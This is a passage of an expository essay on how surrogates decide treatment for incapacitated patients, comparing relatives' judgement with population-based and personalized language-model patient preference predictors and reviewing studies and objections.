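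If a patient said at 50, while healthy, that she would rather die than live in a nursing home, she may have made the same mistake as other healthy people and underestimated how well she would adapt. Under substituted judgment, the surrogate should decide as the patient would, but this standard doesn't specify whether to use the view she stated at 50 or the one she might have held after getting used to the home. Surveys of other patients can show how likely people are to adapt, but not whether the surrogate should still follow her earlier wish if she would have adapted.

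### Predicting from similar patients

If surrogates do little better than someone who knows the popular answer, perhaps doctors should look that answer up. In 2007, Shalowitz and colleagues tested this idea with a simple rule based on American surveys. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if she has at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that otherwise she doesn't. In scenarios from the earlier studies, the rule was right 78.5% of the time, and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time in the same scenarios.

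The tie is impressive for a rule that uses only the patient's prognosis. But Shalowitz and colleagues could only use scenarios that the surveys covered, such as comas, and they suspect that these were easier than the rest. Many scenarios also gave no numerical odds, so they had to assume that the rule would predict treatment when the description was hopeful and no treatment when it was gloomy.

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed version, the patient preference predictor. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026), they suggested surveying large numbers of people about their age, religion, education, health, values and experiences, and asking what treatment they would want in various scenarios. A statistical model would then compare an incapacitated patient with these people and estimate how likely she is to want a treatment. The predictor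 should do better for most patients than a surrogate who projects his own preferences, because it would draw on thousands of people instead of one, but researchers have yet to show this.

The predictor would be least accurate for people unlike others of their age and background. If 90% of similar patients would refuse antibiotics, a doctor who always follows the prediction will be wrong about every patient in the other 10%. A relative might know that a particular patient is in that 10%.

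### A model trained on the patient's own words

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp and colleagues (2024) propose to solve this problem by further training a general language model on what the patient has left behind, such as messages and other writing. The doctor or surrogate could then ask the model what the patient would want. Sinnott-Armstrong, Wendler and Rid (2026) describe the result as something like a "digital psychological twin".

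In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) objects that if the patient's writing shows what she would want, people can read it themselves, in context. If it doesn't, the model will still produce a plausible answer, based at best on what people in general want, and the family might mistake a typical person's opinion for hers.

The danger Marchegiani describes is serious, but her two cases leave out the patient who has written nothing about ventilators but a great deal about risk, pain, independence and her grandchildren. None of these remarks would settle whether she would want one, but a program might combine thousands of such weak clues better than a relative could. We would need experiments to find out.

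So far there is little evidence. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, had 15 people train a prototype to speak for them in care planning, and report 86.7% agreement with it. This figure isn't comparable with the 68%, because someone can agree with a reasonable answer from a program she has just trained even if she wouldn't have given that answer herself.

*Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, a 2026 conference abstract, addresses the worry about typical opinions. It cites earlier work in which language models predicted the average patient's choices with about 70% accuracy, after training on people with similar preferences. Because those people differed so little, the result can't show whether a model ignores individual differences. The researchers therefore tested GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, on varied preferences about accepting a donor kidney. *Can Large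 Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (2026) describes a similar test with 50 cancer patients. But the patients in both tests were synthetic, and a statistical model of real patients' answers generated their choices. Even a perfect score would show only that GPT-4 can recover the pattern in that statistical model.

*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), a small pilot study of language models answering clinical questions, found that the models lean towards different values by default and differ in how much they respond to what a patient says she wants. A model that keeps to its default after the patient has disagreed is a poor candidate to speak for her. The study did not measure how often a model trained on one person's writing gives a typical person's answer instead of hers. To measure that, researchers could collect people's answers before giving the model the questions, then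 check whether it predicts those answers better than guessing the most popular answer would, and whether it does worse when trained on a stranger's writing.

Even that experiment would test the model on people who can still speak. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures*, a review of related models, notes that once someone has lost capacity, there is no correct answer to check a prediction against, and that serious illness can radically change preferences. The models it covers predict how patients will rate their own health and quality of life after treatment, and their performance was poor to moderate. Their most useful input was often what the patient had reported before treatment.

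### Who should decide how to decide?

Doctors who rely on an accurate predictor might still fail to respect the patient. If they withhold antibiotics from a man because most men like him would refuse them, he could reasonably complain that they treated him as a member of a group and never considered his own reasons. The same complaint applies to a relative who knows little about him and thinks "nobody would want to live like that", and who has less data than the predictor, but it doesn't apply to a relative who knows a lot about him.

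The complaint is stronger when a group has bad reasons for its preference. Howard and colleagues write that African Americans tend to prefer aggressive treatment at the end of life partly because they don't trust medical staff to do everything they can. A predictor that got such a preference right could carry the effects of past mistreatment into the next decision.

Respecting someone's autonomy may also mean letting her choose who decides for her. Howard and colleagues cite surveys in which most patients want their loved ones to make these decisions. Most also prefer a method that predicts their wishes more accurately to one that spares their family stress. Patients could fill in a form in advance saying whether a relative's judgement or a predictor's output should settle the decision, but many would never do that either.

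Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had recently made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult. Twenty-one would support using a predictor if it made surrogates more accurate. One woman, deciding for her husband of more than 60 years, thought it might reassure surrogates that "you're not alone in this mess". Of the five who opposed it, two thought surrogates should do what is medically best, whatever the patient would have chosen. Another worried that an algorithm would discriminate.

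People could support having a predictor without being willing to obey it. Of the 26, 24 thought the surrogate should decide whether to use one, and five feared hospitals would use it to deny expensive care. Several saw no need for it in their own case because they were sure they knew what the patient wanted. They may have been right, but so many confident surrogates have been wrong that their certainty isn't enough reason to do without a prediction. The sample was small, and doctors had picked people they knew, so the figure of 21 out of 26 is a rough guide at best.

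Howard and colleagues suggest, as one compromise, treating the prediction as a default. The doctor would tell the surrogate what similar patients want and propose to do that unless the surrogate objects. This seems the best option, so long as the prediction is reliable and surrogates object only when they know something specific about the patient. For example, some Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions in all circumstances, and a wife who knows that her husband is one of them should overrule any prediction that he would accept blood.

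A vaguer feeling that the patient is different deserves less trust. In the stroke study, surrogates chose the less popular answer 143 times, and the patient had chosen it too in only 53 of those cases. Those surrogates didn't know which answer was more popular, and some might have hesitated if a doctor had told them.
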